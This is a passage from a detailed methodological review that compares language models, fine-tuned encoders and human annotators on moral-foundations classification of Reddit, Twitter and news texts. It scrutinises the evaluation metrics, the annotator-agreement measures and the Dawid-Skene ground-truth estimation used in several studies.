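| Entailment model | 0.62 / 0.21 | 0.58 / 0.20 | 0.69 / 0.14 |
| RoBERTa trained on everyday life | – | 0.65 / 0.33 | 0.65 / 0.29 |
| RoBERTa trained on US politics | 0.71 / 0.34 | – | 0.75 / 0.21 |
| RoBERTa trained on French politics | 0.75 / 0.36 | 0.68 / 0.35 | – |
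| Answering "non-moral" every time | 0.48 / 0 | 0.50 / 0 | about 0.65 / 0 |

Both zero-shot methods scored highest on French politics by the weighted measure but lowest there by the other measure. A program that labelled every French comment non-moral would have scored within 0.04 of both methods on the weighted measure without identifying any moral foundations.

The weighted measure also makes the entailment model look nearly as good as Davinci, and Bulla and colleagues describe it that way. But on fairness, Davinci scored between 0.33 and 0.42 on the three parts, while the entailment model scored between 0.05 and 0.18. The entailment model did slightly better on sanctity, at 0.14 against about 0.10, but both scores are too low to be of much use. RoBERTa beat both on average even though it had trained on a different part of the corpus, but it had an advantage because all three parts came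 from the same website and annotation project.

Davinci is several generations old, so these results are now of historical interest, but the problem with the measure still matters. Rathje and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, whose accuracy on Reddit comments was between 0.90 and 0.98 for every foundation. They point out that most of those correct answers were for comments that didn't express the foundation.

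Rathje and colleagues used a separate prompt for each foundation. It gave a definition, asked whether the comment expressed that foundation and requested a 1 or a 0. They kept the corpus's own labels, so they tested proportionality and equality separately. F1 for some of the labels came out as follows:

| Label | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Any moral sentiment | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Care | 0.53 | 0.50 |
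| Sanctity | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Proportionality | 0.17 | 0.13 |

GPT-4 Turbo, the newer model, did better than GPT-4 on average across the sentiment, emotion and offensiveness tests in the same study, but slightly worse on these three foundations. The Reddit corpus came out in 2022 and GPT-4 Turbo's training data runs to December 2023, so the model may have been trained on the comments together with their labels, but its scores show no sign that any such exposure helped.

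A BERT model fine-tuned on Reddit comments beat the GPT models, although only narrowly for moral sentiment as a whole. But when Rathje and colleagues applied a BERT model fine-tuned on tweets to Reddit, it did worse than the GPT models on several foundations. They recommend GPT despite its low scores because researchers with a new kind of text usually have no classifier trained on it. MoralBERT similarly lost its lead over GPT-4 on Facebook posts.

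### GPT-4 and the individual annotators

An F1 of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would do. In *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) scored both models and annotators on the Reddit corpus. They tested an entailment model and six generative models, ranging from Llama-2 and Mistral, with about 7 billion parameters each, to GPT-4.

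They used 5,594 of the corpus's 17,886 comments. They left out all the comments on French politics because the annotators had agreed poorly on them. From the rest, they removed comments that only one person had labelled, comments whose annotators had reported being unsure, and comments that had received both a moral label and "non-moral". They counted a foundation as present if at least half of the annotators had marked it, so one was enough when a comment had only two annotators.

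Removing these comments makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also makes the test easier, because the comments people disagree about are probably the hard ones. Skorski and Landowska call the evaluation biased for this reason. The scores below apply to fairly clear-cut comments and would probably be lower on the whole corpus.

The table gives the results of prompting in two steps, first for whether a comment was moral and then, if the answer was yes, for which foundations it expressed. Precision and recall are weighted averages over the foundations, and the last five columns give F1.

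| Model | Precision | Recall | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
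| GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

All the generative models had higher recall than precision, so they assigned more labels than the annotators did. Llama-3 70B found most of the foundations the annotators had labelled, but roughly two thirds of its labels were wrong. GPT-4 had the highest F1 for every foundation, and its score for care was well above its scores for the other foundations.

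The form of the prompt mattered a good deal. When one prompt contained both questions, GPT-4 labelled too many comments as moral. It caught 99% of the moral comments, but 43% of the comments it flagged were not moral. (The published table has these two figures the other way round, which doesn't fit the accuracy it reports.) Asking the questions separately raised GPT-4's F1 for moral content from 0.72 to 0.81 but lowered GPT-3.5's from 0.76 to 0.73. Labelled examples also helped some models. With twelve in the prompt, Mixtral's average F1 over the foundations rose from 0.43 to 0.48.

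To compare the models with people, Bulla and colleagues excluded one annotator at a time and took the majority view of the others as correct. They then scored the excluded annotator and each model against that majority. On the everyday comments, the annotators' weighted F1 averaged 0.59. GPT-4 scored 0.66 with the two-step prompt, and most of its advantage came from care (0.83 against the annotators' 0.73) and sanctity (0.39 against 0.29). On fairness and authority, it scored within 0.02 of the annotators.

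With the single prompt, though, GPT-4 scored 0.56, below the annotators. So whether GPT-4 "outperforms humans" on this test depends on which of two reasonable prompts the researcher chose, and Bulla and colleagues chose after seeing both results. The comparison also favours a model that gives conventional answers, because a majority vote cancels out personal quirks, and a model with few quirks can come closer to the vote than a typical voter does. Bulla and colleagues similarly say that GPT-4's answers seem to resemble the average judgement more than any one person's judgement does.

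They also compared the models with the best annotator for each foundation. Overall F1 was 0.71 for these annotators and 0.69 for GPT-4. The gap was widest for authority, where the annotator scored 0.67 and GPT-4 scored 0.23. But every recall figure for authority in that comparison is a multiple of 0.25, which suggests that only four of the comments expressed it.

### DeBERTa against Claude and GPT models

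Skorski and Landowska published the study with the most pessimistic results in July 2025. They used nearly all of the Twitter and Reddit corpora, including the disputed texts, and applied the any-annotator rule. They fine-tuned two versions of DeBERTa as classifiers. They trained the first on four fifths of a corpus and tested it on the rest, and trained the second on all of one corpus and tested it on the other corpus.

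They compared it with three Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4) and two from OpenAI (GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini). o4-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The paper's text sometimes has "o1-mini" instead, but the result tables and the stated release date of April 2025 fit o4-mini.

Each cell below gives F1 and then the false negative rate for the shorter of the two prompts tested. The false negative rate for DeBERTa is one minus its reported recall, for a reason explained below. The table omits Haiku 3.5, which did worse than both Sonnet models on every row.

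| | DeBERTa, same corpus | DeBERTa, other corpus | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | o4-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reddit** | | | | | | |
| Any moral content | 0.81 / 0.14 | 0.78 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.18 | 0.78 / 0.18 | 0.68 / 0.41 | 0.71 / 0.35 |
| Care | 0.71 / 0.28 | 0.62 / 0.27 | 0.62 / 0.36 | 0.61 / 0.32 | 0.54 / 0.47 | 0.55 / 0.48 |
| Fairness | 0.64 / 0.22 | 0.56 / 0.27 | 0.56 / 0.39 | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.31 / 0.77 |
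| Loyalty | 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.39 / 0.59 | 0.38 / 0.58 | 0.40 / 0.54 | 0.22 / 0.80 | 0.14 / 0.89 |
| Authority | 0.59 / 0.36 | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.46 / 0.52 | 0.42 / 0.57 | 0.29 / 0.77 | 0.38 / 0.62 |
| Sanctity | 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.39 / 0.47 | 0.32 / 0.70 | 0.33 / 0.70 | 0.16 / 0.86 | 0.12 / 0.90 |
| **Twitter** | | | | | | |
| Any moral content | 0.93 / 0.04 | 0.90 / 0.07 | 0.88 / 0.16 | 0.88 / 0.15 | 0.80 / 0.31 | 0.80 / 0.29 |
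| Care | 0.79 / 0.23 | 0.70 / 0.25 | 0.66 / 0.30 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.62 / 0.40 | 0.58 / 0.45 |
| Fairness | 0.78 / 0.23 | 0.63 / 0.18 | 0.69 / 0.29 | 0.67 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.73 |
| Loyalty | 0.70 / 0.27 | 0.54 / 0.32 | 0.40 / 0.71 | 0.43 / 0.68 | 0.28 / 0.79 | 0.18 / 0.88 |
| Authority | 0.74 / 0.26 | 0.60 / 0.36 | 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.49 / 0.58 | 0.38 / 0.70 | 0.44 / 0.60 |
| Sanctity | 0.67 / 0.35 | 0.51 / 0.38 | 0.41 / 0.67 | 0.42 / 0.65 | 0.27 / 0.78 | 0.22 / 0.84 |

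DeBERTa scored highest in every comparison when it had trained on the same corpus, but its lead varied a lot. At detecting any moral content on Reddit, it scored 0.81 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.78. At detecting loyalty on Twitter, it scored 0.70 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.43, missing two thirds of the loyalty tweets.

The narrow gap for moral content is less impressive than it looks. The reported error rates imply that 57% of the Reddit comments and 79% of the tweets carried at least one label. A program that called every text moral would therefore have an F1 of 0.72 on Reddit and 0.88 on Twitter, where Sonnet 4 also scored 0.88. On Twitter, balanced accuracy, which doesn't reward that strategy, was 0.76 for Sonnet 4 and 0.87 for DeBERTa.

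Skorski and Landowska report false negative rates of 58% to 90% as a systematic weakness of language models, but those rates are for loyalty and sanctity. Sonnet 4 missed 25% of the care tweets, about the same as DeBERTa.

They also say that the models under-detect moral content by giving too few labels. We can check this with their figures, because recall divided by precision equals the number of times a model used a label divided by the number of times the annotators did. On Twitter, Sonnet 4 used the loyalty label about half as often as the annotators, which fits the claim. On Reddit, it used the label 1.3 times as often as they did but still missed 54% of the loyalty comments, because it applied the label to different comments from the ones they had picked. The claim also depends on counting every label from every annotator as correct. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) models the annotators'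 disagreements instead and finds the opposite.

### How much of the lead comes from the training corpus

A social scientist with a new collection of text has no classifier trained on it, so the second column of the table is more relevant. Averaged over the five foundations on Reddit, F1 was 0.58 for DeBERTa trained on Reddit, 0.49 for DeBERTa trained on tweets and 0.47 for Sonnet 3.7. Training on tweets instead of Reddit removed about four fifths of DeBERTa's lead over Sonnet 3.7. The tweet-trained DeBERTa was within 0.01 of the better Sonnet model on care, fairness and loyalty, and clearly ahead only on authority and sanctity.

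On Twitter, the same averages were 0.74, 0.60 and 0.53, so the lead shrank from 0.20 to about 0.06. Both Sonnet models overtook DeBERTa on fairness. DeBERTa's average AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, also fell, from 0.87 to 0.78 on Reddit and from 0.89 to 0.76 on Twitter, so the loss isn't an effect of badly chosen cut-offs.

For authority on Reddit, Skorski and Landowska list a false negative rate of 0.137 for DeBERTa, which implies a recall of 0.863, but they list a recall of 0.638. The two figures must come from different cut-offs. For the prompted models, which answered only yes or no, the two figures are consistent.

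Skorski and Landowska don't say how they chose DeBERTa's cut-offs. They define a balanced error rate, the mean of the false negative and false positive rates, so one cut-off may minimise that rate while the other maximises F1. If they chose the cut-offs using the test texts, DeBERTa's F1 scores are the best it could have achieved on those texts, an advantage the prompted models didn't have.

Reporting DeBERTa's F1 and its miss rate at different cut-offs exaggerates its advantage over Sonnet 4 in missed labels. For sanctity on Reddit, the published miss rates are 13% for DeBERTa and 70% for Sonnet 4. At the cut-off that gave DeBERTa its F1 of 0.44, it missed 43% of the sanctity comments, which is still much better than Sonnet 4.

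### What longer prompts changed

Skorski and Landowska then tried longer prompts, which stressed that a text can express several foundations and included instructions meant to raise recall. They describe the improvements as minimal and inconsistent, with F1 gains of up to 0.078. These are the averages over the five foundations on Twitter, with the shorter prompt first:

| Model | F1 | False negative rate | False positive rate |
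|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 0.50 → 0.31 | 0.16 → 0.30 |
| Sonnet 4 | 0.53 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.41 | 0.17 → 0.23 |
| Haiku 3.5 | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.53 | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| o4-mini | 0.43 → 0.54 | 0.62 → 0.49 | 0.16 → 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.65 | 0.15 → 0.09 |

"Minimal" doesn't fit these numbers well. The average gain for o4-mini was 0.11, and GPT-4o-mini's F1 for fairness rose by 0.20. GPT-4o-mini also made fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. With the longer prompt, Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.59 on Twitter, nearly the same as the 0.60 of DeBERTa trained on Reddit. The published table of changes omits Sonnet 3.7, although that model's false negative rate fell the most.

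The longer prompt's effect is more fairly described as inconsistent. On Reddit, it cut Sonnet 3.7's average false negative rate from 0.51 to 0.27 but raised its false positive rate from 0.14 to 0.33, and F1 slipped from 0.47 to 0.46. With the longer prompt, the model applied the loyalty label nearly four times as often as the annotators had. In effect, the prompt lowered the model's cut-off for assigning a label, which helps on Twitter, where the foundations are common, but reduces precision on Reddit, where most of them are rarer. A high false negative rate under one prompt is therefore partly due to the prompt, and a researcher who cares most about missed cases can reduce it by changing the prompt.

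The Reddit results for o4-mini are unusable. In the table for longer prompts, they are identical to those for Haiku 3.5, to three decimal places, for moral content and all five foundations. This is almost certainly a copying error. It also affects the table of changes, where the gains listed for o4-mini on Reddit are actually differences between the two models.

In Skorski and Landowska's data, a small encoder trained on a corpus's own labels clearly beats the prompted models of early 2025 on that corpus, especially for loyalty, authority and sanctity. On a different corpus, the encoder's advantage over the best of those models is small, and on Twitter a longer prompt removed most of it. Skorski and Landowska conclude that language models have "fundamental limitations" in moral reasoning, which is a broader claim than these data support.

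### Later tests

None of the generative models above is newer than May 2025, and later comparisons on these corpora have not always used later models. Fu and Rizoiu published theirs in September 2026, but the zero-shot models in it date from 2024. One is GPT-4o-mini with the prompts from *MoVa*, which ask about all the foundations in one request. The other is Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with a plain prompt. F1 on the three main corpora was:

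| Model | Twitter corpus | Reddit corpus | News corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, *MoVa* prompts | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Mformer and CHARM, which had been trained on these corpora, predictably scored higher on all three. With Skorski and Landowska's shorter prompt, GPT-4o-mini had averaged 0.35 on Twitter and 0.30 on Reddit, also with any-annotator labels. The two studies didn't use exactly the same test texts and may have turned the model's answers into labels differently, but the gap of about 0.2 between these two tests of one model is larger than most of the gaps between models in either study.

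Newer models have been tested on related tasks. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) tests GPT-5-mini and Llama 4 Scout with prompts that ask for the foundation behind each moral phrase. However, the main task is to decide whether a passage moralises, meaning that it uses a moral value to support a demand. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) still describes fine-tuned BERT as the state of the art in classifying moral values.

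The best reason to expect higher scores from recent models comes from political science. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text coding from 14 papers with 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers, all using the same instructions. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and the disagreements were concentrated in texts on which the students also disagreed. These were political science tasks, though, and the same level of agreement may not hold for a category as vague as sanctity.

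## Annotator disagreement and the choice of ground truth

Every score so far depends on treating some set of human labels as correct. But the people who labelled the three corpora often disagreed, and researchers have to turn their conflicting labels into one answer per text before they can score a model. The method they choose can affect the score more than the choice of model. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 65% of the tweets that expressed sanctity, but in *Beyond Human Judgment*, a later paper by the same two researchers, it missed 8%.

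### Instructions to the annotators

The students who labelled the Twitter corpus went through repeated training sessions. In the early stages they discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed their labels, but they then labelled the tweets independently. Hoover and colleagues told them to aim for consistency, but to avoid shortcuts that put agreement with the other annotators ahead of their own judgement. The researchers thought that too much pressure to agree would hide real differences in how people read moral language, so they deliberately left room for some disagreement in the corpus.

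The crowd workers on the news corpus had one online training session, because the designers wanted quick, intuitive reactions.

Differences in how the projects defined the foundations probably explain little of the difference between the corpora. Nguyen and colleagues compared the definitions given to annotators and found them consistent, except that the Reddit project split fairness into equality and proportionality. All three projects described both the virtue and the vice of each foundation.

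### How often they agreed

The simplest measure of agreement is Pₒ, the share of pairs of judgements that match. It is always high for a rare foundation, because most of the matches are two people agreeing that an ordinary text has nothing to do with it. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting Pₑ, the agreement we would expect if the annotators used each label as often as they did but placed it at random:

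κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For a rare foundation Pₑ is close to 1, so a few disagreements are enough to pull kappa down. Some researchers consider this too harsh and report the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which sets Pₑ to 0.5 whatever the real frequencies are. With two possible answers, the formula becomes:

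PABAK = 2Pₒ − 1

*Beyond Human Judgment* gives these PABAK values:

| Foundation | Reddit corpus | Twitter corpus | News corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctity | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Loyalty | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Care | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Any moral content | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

A PABAK of 0.83 means that 91.5% of pairs of judgements match, and 0.52 means that 76% do. Going by this table, Reddit annotators agreed most often about sanctity.

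PABAK can mislead when a foundation is rare, because it is just raw agreement on a different scale. Suppose two annotators each mark 20 of 1,000 texts for sanctity and never mark the same one. They still agree on the 960 texts that neither marked, so their PABAK is 0.92, but their kappa is −0.02.

The hateful and offensive tweets in the Twitter corpus come close to this. For the virtue pole of sanctity, Hoover and colleagues report a PABAK of 0.98 and a kappa of 0.10. By majority vote, only six of those 4,961 tweets expressed it. (Their table also has a column for the whole corpus, but it repeats the Hurricane Sandy figures in every row, so it can't be used.)

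We can also roughly check the Reddit figure. About 10% of the comments have a sanctity label from at least one annotator, and a PABAK of 0.83 means that 8.5% of pairs of judgements differ. All of these differences must come from that 10%, because the annotators agree on every comment that nobody marked. There can therefore be very few comments that every annotator labelled with sanctity.

*Learning Moral Diversity* measures annotator agreement on the Twitter corpus with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. It finds low to moderate agreement on all five foundations, and noticeably less on loyalty, authority and sanctity than on care and fairness.

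Annotators also disagreed about whether a text was moral at all. *Moral Association Graph*, a study of how models infer moral content, kept a tweet as non-moral only if every annotator had labelled it non-moral, and as moral only if no annotator had. This left 2,651 non-moral and 9,759 moral tweets out of more than 30,000.

### Annotators' habits

Annotators' disagreement is partly predictable, so it isn't only carelessness. *Learning Moral Diversity* tests this by adding a layer to BERT that learns how each annotator in the Twitter corpus tends to label. The model predicts whether a particular annotator labelled a particular tweet as virtue, vice or neither. Averaged over the foundations, F1 was 0.63 for ordinary fine-tuned BERT and 0.73 with the added layer. The gain was largest for sanctity (0.56 to 0.73) and authority (0.57 to 0.71) and smallest for fairness (0.70 to 0.75).

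A good part of the disagreement comes from habit, as some annotators gave moral labels freely and others rarely did. These habits also varied by foundation. For example, two annotators who both leaned towards "harm" and away from "care" had opposite tendencies on fairness. The researchers had no access to the annotators' politics or questionnaire answers, so they couldn't say whether the habits reflect moral outlook or different ideas of how much evidence a label needs.

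### The same answers under two rules

Most studies settle disagreements with one of two rules. Under the any-annotator rule, a text is labelled with a foundation if at least one annotator marked that foundation. The majority rule requires marks from at least half of the annotators, or more than half in some studies.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comments, most annotators marked 20 for sanctity, a single annotator marked another 80, and nobody marked the remaining 900. A model flags 18 of the 20, 17 of the 80 and 30 of the 900, or 65 in all.

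| | Any-annotator rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that count as sanctity | 100 | 20 |
| Of these, found by the model | 35 | 18 |
| False negative rate | 65% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 30/900 = 3.3% | 47/980 = 4.8% |
| Precision | 35/65 = 0.54 | 18/65 = 0.28 |
| F1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.93 |

The model's answers are the same in both columns. Switching to the majority rule removes 80 disputed comments from the positives. The model had missed most of them, so its false negative rate falls sharply. But the 17 it had flagged become false positives, so precision falls by about half. F1 is twice the number of positives found, divided by the number of comments flagged plus the number of positives, which gives 70/165 before the switch and 36/85 after. The two changes cancel out here, but they wouldn't with other numbers. A researcher who reported only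 the false negative rate could call this model very poor or excellent, depending on the rule, and balanced accuracy is nearly as sensitive to that choice.

Individual annotators also have high false negative rates under the any-annotator rule. According to *Learning Moral Diversity*, 9.3% of the individual judgements in the Twitter corpus marked sanctity, while about 22% of tweets were marked sanctity by at least one annotator. A typical annotator therefore missed about 58% of the tweets that count as sanctity under this rule, and Claude Sonnet 4 missed 65%. For care, a typical annotator missed about half and Claude Sonnet 4 missed a quarter. The comparison favours the annotators, because every mark they make is correct by definition, but it shows that a high false negative rate under this rule does not indicate a weakness specific to models.

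Another problem with the rule is that adding annotators increases the number of positives. If each annotator marks 3% of texts by mistake, independently of the others, 9% of texts will have at least one mistaken mark with three annotators and 14% will with five. Every Hurricane Sandy tweet had three annotators, while most of the Black Lives Matter tweets had five.

Ties are also a problem for the majority rule. Most of the election tweets had four annotators, and Hoover and colleagues counted two out of four as a majority. Based on their figures, requiring more than half would remove about 1,800 of the roughly 3,400 moral labels on those tweets.

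### Estimating the truth with the Dawid-Skene model

Both rules give every annotator the same weight. Dawid and Skene proposed an alternative in 1979 that estimates each text's true label and each annotator's reliability together. It gives more weight to annotators who often agree with the others on difficult texts and less to those who label almost at random.

The model gives each annotator j a table of probabilities θ. The entry θⱼ(k, y) is the chance that annotator j answers y when the true answer is k. For one foundation there are two possible answers, so the table amounts to a recall and a false positive rate. If π(k) is the overall frequency of answer k, and yᵢⱼ is what annotator j said about text i, then the probability that the true answer zᵢ is k is

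Pr(zᵢ = k) ∝ π(k) × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

The product runs over everyone who labelled the text. Since π and θ are unknown at the start, the usual procedure is to guess the true labels, estimate how reliable each annotator would be if the guess were right, use those reliabilities to improve the guess, and repeat until nothing changes.

*Beyond Human Judgment* uses a version with weak priors, which are starting assumptions that the data can easily override. The prior on π treats all frequencies as equally likely. The prior on each row of θ is a Dirichlet distribution with a weight of 2 on the correct answer and 0.5 on each wrong one. With two possible answers, the expected annotator accuracy is therefore 2/2.5 = 80%, and this prior carries about as much weight as two or three observations.

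The model assumes that each text has one true answer and that, given this answer, annotators make their mistakes independently. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which uses the method to combine two language models' labels for code comments, states the independence assumption and starts the estimate from 400 human labels. The assumption is doubtful for moral foundations because students who trained together probably overlook some of the same things, and the model would treat these shared omissions as strong evidence that a foundation was absent.

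Language models can share habits as well. In *The Moralization Corpus*, asking the models to explain their answers made them agree with one another more often but didn't make them more accurate overall.

### Results of *Beyond Human Judgment*

Skorski and Landowska applied this method to more than 250,000 annotations of over 100,000 texts from the three corpora, made by nearly 700 annotators. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. They told each model that it was an expert in moral psychology and asked it, in a single request, for a true or false answer for each of the five foundations. For each language model and corpus, they fitted the Dawid-Skene model to the human labels with the language model added as another annotator, then compared the language model's estimated error rates with those of the human annotators.

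On average, the language models missed 19.4% of the texts that expressed a foundation, and the annotators missed 52.7%. False positive rates were 16.1% for the models and 10.1% for the annotators. The paper concludes that the models typically rank among the top 25% of annotators in balanced accuracy, and that people systematically overlook moral content.

Averaging the published rates within each corpus gives a more mixed picture:

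| Corpus | Missed by models | Missed by annotators | False positives, models | False positives, annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 15% | 50% | 17% | 6% |
| Twitter | 18% | 51% | 19% | 8% |
| News | 23% | 58% | 13% | 15% |

*Beyond Human Judgment* describes the models' false positive rate as slightly higher than people's. This is true on average only because the crowd workers on the news corpus had so many false positives themselves. The models wrongly flagged about three times as many Reddit texts as the trained annotators did, and more than twice as many tweets.

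The models did not outperform the annotators on every measure. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick had balanced accuracies of 0.68 and 0.62 at deciding whether a Reddit comment had any moral content, while the annotators averaged 0.75. Both models were also slightly below the human average at recognising fairness in the Reddit comments. The Reddit rankings compare the models with only six annotators.

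The paper also reports a fourth model, GPT-5 mini, on the news corpus alone. It was the newest of the four, and it did worst:

| Balanced accuracy, news corpus | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
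| GPT-5 mini | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Average annotator | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

GPT-5 mini was about as good as an average crowd worker at recognising loyalty, authority and sanctity, but it does not appear in the paper's abstract or its tables of error rates. OpenAI's models may be missing from the Twitter results because Microsoft's Azure service, which hosts them, rejected about 10% of the tweets as abusive or sexual.

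### Claude Sonnet 4 in the two papers

The contrast between the two papers is sharpest for sanctity in the Twitter corpus:

| Claude Sonnet 4, sanctity, Twitter | Source of the correct labels | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Moral Gap*, shorter prompt | any-annotator rule | 65% | 10% |
| *The Moral Gap*, longer prompt | any-annotator rule | 42% | 22% |
| *Beyond Human Judgment* | Dawid-Skene estimate | 8% | 12% |

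Most of the gap probably comes from the labels, although the prompts also differ and the first two rows show that the prompt makes a difference. With the shorter prompt, the error rates imply that the model flagged about 15% of all tweets. In the later paper, the average annotator marked 41% of the true sanctity tweets and 7% of the others, and 9.3% of all judgements marked sanctity, which suggests a true share of about 6%. At that share, Claude Sonnet 4 would have flagged about 17% of the tweets. The proportion of tweets flagged therefore seems to have been similar in both studies, while the proportion that counted as sanctity fell from 22% to around 6%.

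### How far the language model decides the truth

Many of the marks that the any-annotator rule accepts must be mistakes, so a smaller set of positives is not in itself a flaw. The more serious problem is that the language model is one of the annotators whose answers determine the ground truth. Putting the published error rates into the formula shows how much the model's answers count. The table gives the probability that a tweet expresses sanctity, assuming three average annotators and a true share of 6%.

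| Annotators who marked the tweet | Claude's answer left out | Claude says yes | Claude says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 11% | under 1% |
| One | 13% | 52% | 1% |
| Two | 56% | 91% | 10% |
| Three | 92% | 99% | 50% |

Suppose two of the three annotators mark a tweet as sanctity and Claude doesn't. The majority rule would count this as a miss, but here the tweet has only a 10% chance of being sanctity, so it barely adds to Claude's false negative rate, and the two annotators are probably wrong. If only one annotator marks the tweet, Claude's answer determines the label.

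The actual calculation uses separate error rates for each annotator, so a careful annotator would count for more than this. Claude's heavy weight may also be justified if it is more reliable than any one student. But the evidence for its reliability comes from labels that its own answers helped to determine, so its low false negative rate is not an independent test. The problem is worst in the news corpus, where the paper lists 73,001 annotations for 54,867 passages, or about 1.3 per passage, so the language model supplied over 40% of all the judgements.

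A cleaner design estimates the truth from the human labels alone and then scores the model against it. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) does this for classifiers of hate speech on TikTok, using 1,200 items with three to six annotators each. It keeps the estimated probabilities instead of rounding them to yes or no. If an item has a 56% chance of being positive and the classifier flags it, the flag counts as 0.56 of a true positive and 0.44 of a false positive.

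The same study also tries a simpler probability based on vote counts, (k + 1)/(N + 2), where k of N annotators said yes. That formula would be a poor choice for sanctity. With three annotators, a text that nobody marked still gets a probability of 0.2, so the 900 unmarked comments in the earlier example would contribute 180 expected cases, compared with 44 from the 100 marked ones.

### Other weaknesses in the newer verdict

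Strict annotators, who use a label sparingly, affect the estimated truth in two ways. When none of them labels a tweet, it almost certainly counts as negative regardless of the language model's label, so a positive label from the model counts as a false positive even if the annotators were careless. When one annotator labels a tweet and the model agrees, the tweet tends to count as positive, and the other annotators are counted as having missed it. Strict annotators will therefore appear to miss a great deal. *Beyond Human Judgment* acknowledges part of this, attributing the models' less balanced errors on the news corpus to the larger number of conservative annotators there.

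The Twitter annotators also worked in separate groups. *Learning Moral Diversity* maps which annotators labelled the same tweets and finds clusters that had few or no tweets in common. It concludes that the data can't put annotator ability and tweet difficulty on a single scale for the whole corpus. An annotator who looks unreliable may have had harder tweets, which undermines any ranking of the language model against all the annotators at once.

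The high human false negative rate in the news corpus may have a simpler cause. The PABAK of 1.00 for any moral content means that every annotation in these data names some foundation, so a "no" for loyalty can only come from someone who highlighted the passage for another foundation. But each worker looked for just one foundation per article. If the analysis counted these as real "no" answers, it recorded workers as missing foundations they had not been asked to look for.

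Skorski and Landowska had an independent expert review posts in which a model had found much more moral content than the annotators had. The expert judged the model right in most cases, which shows that annotators do miss some moral content. The review can't show how often, because the posts were chosen for a large gap in one direction. To compare the annotators' errors with the model's, the expert would also have needed to see texts where the annotators found a foundation and the model didn't, along with some texts that weren't chosen for disagreement.

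The paper prints three posts to which no annotator assigned a foundation. In one, the writer condemns a therapist for revealing what a patient had said and calls this "immoral and extremely disrespectful". The annotators' decision is hard to defend here, although they may have used the Reddit dataset's label for thin morality, which usually counts as no foundation. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the post all five foundations. Care, fairness and loyalty are reasonable, but its justification for sanctity, that the post treats confidentiality as sacred, is a stretch.

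In another post, the writer scolds someone for waiting a week to report a stolen cat to the police. Claude Sonnet 4 marked care, fairness and authority, choosing authority on the grounds that the writer appeals to the police to restore order. But telling someone to report a theft isn't an appeal to a duty to obey. In the third post, the writer asks whether President Macron should "dispose of the Algerian dictator" and says that France did little for the uprisings of 2010 to 2012. The model inferred a concern for the people living under the dictator, which the writer may well have had but doesn't mention. The Twitter guide warned annotators against this kind of speculation about what an author meant.

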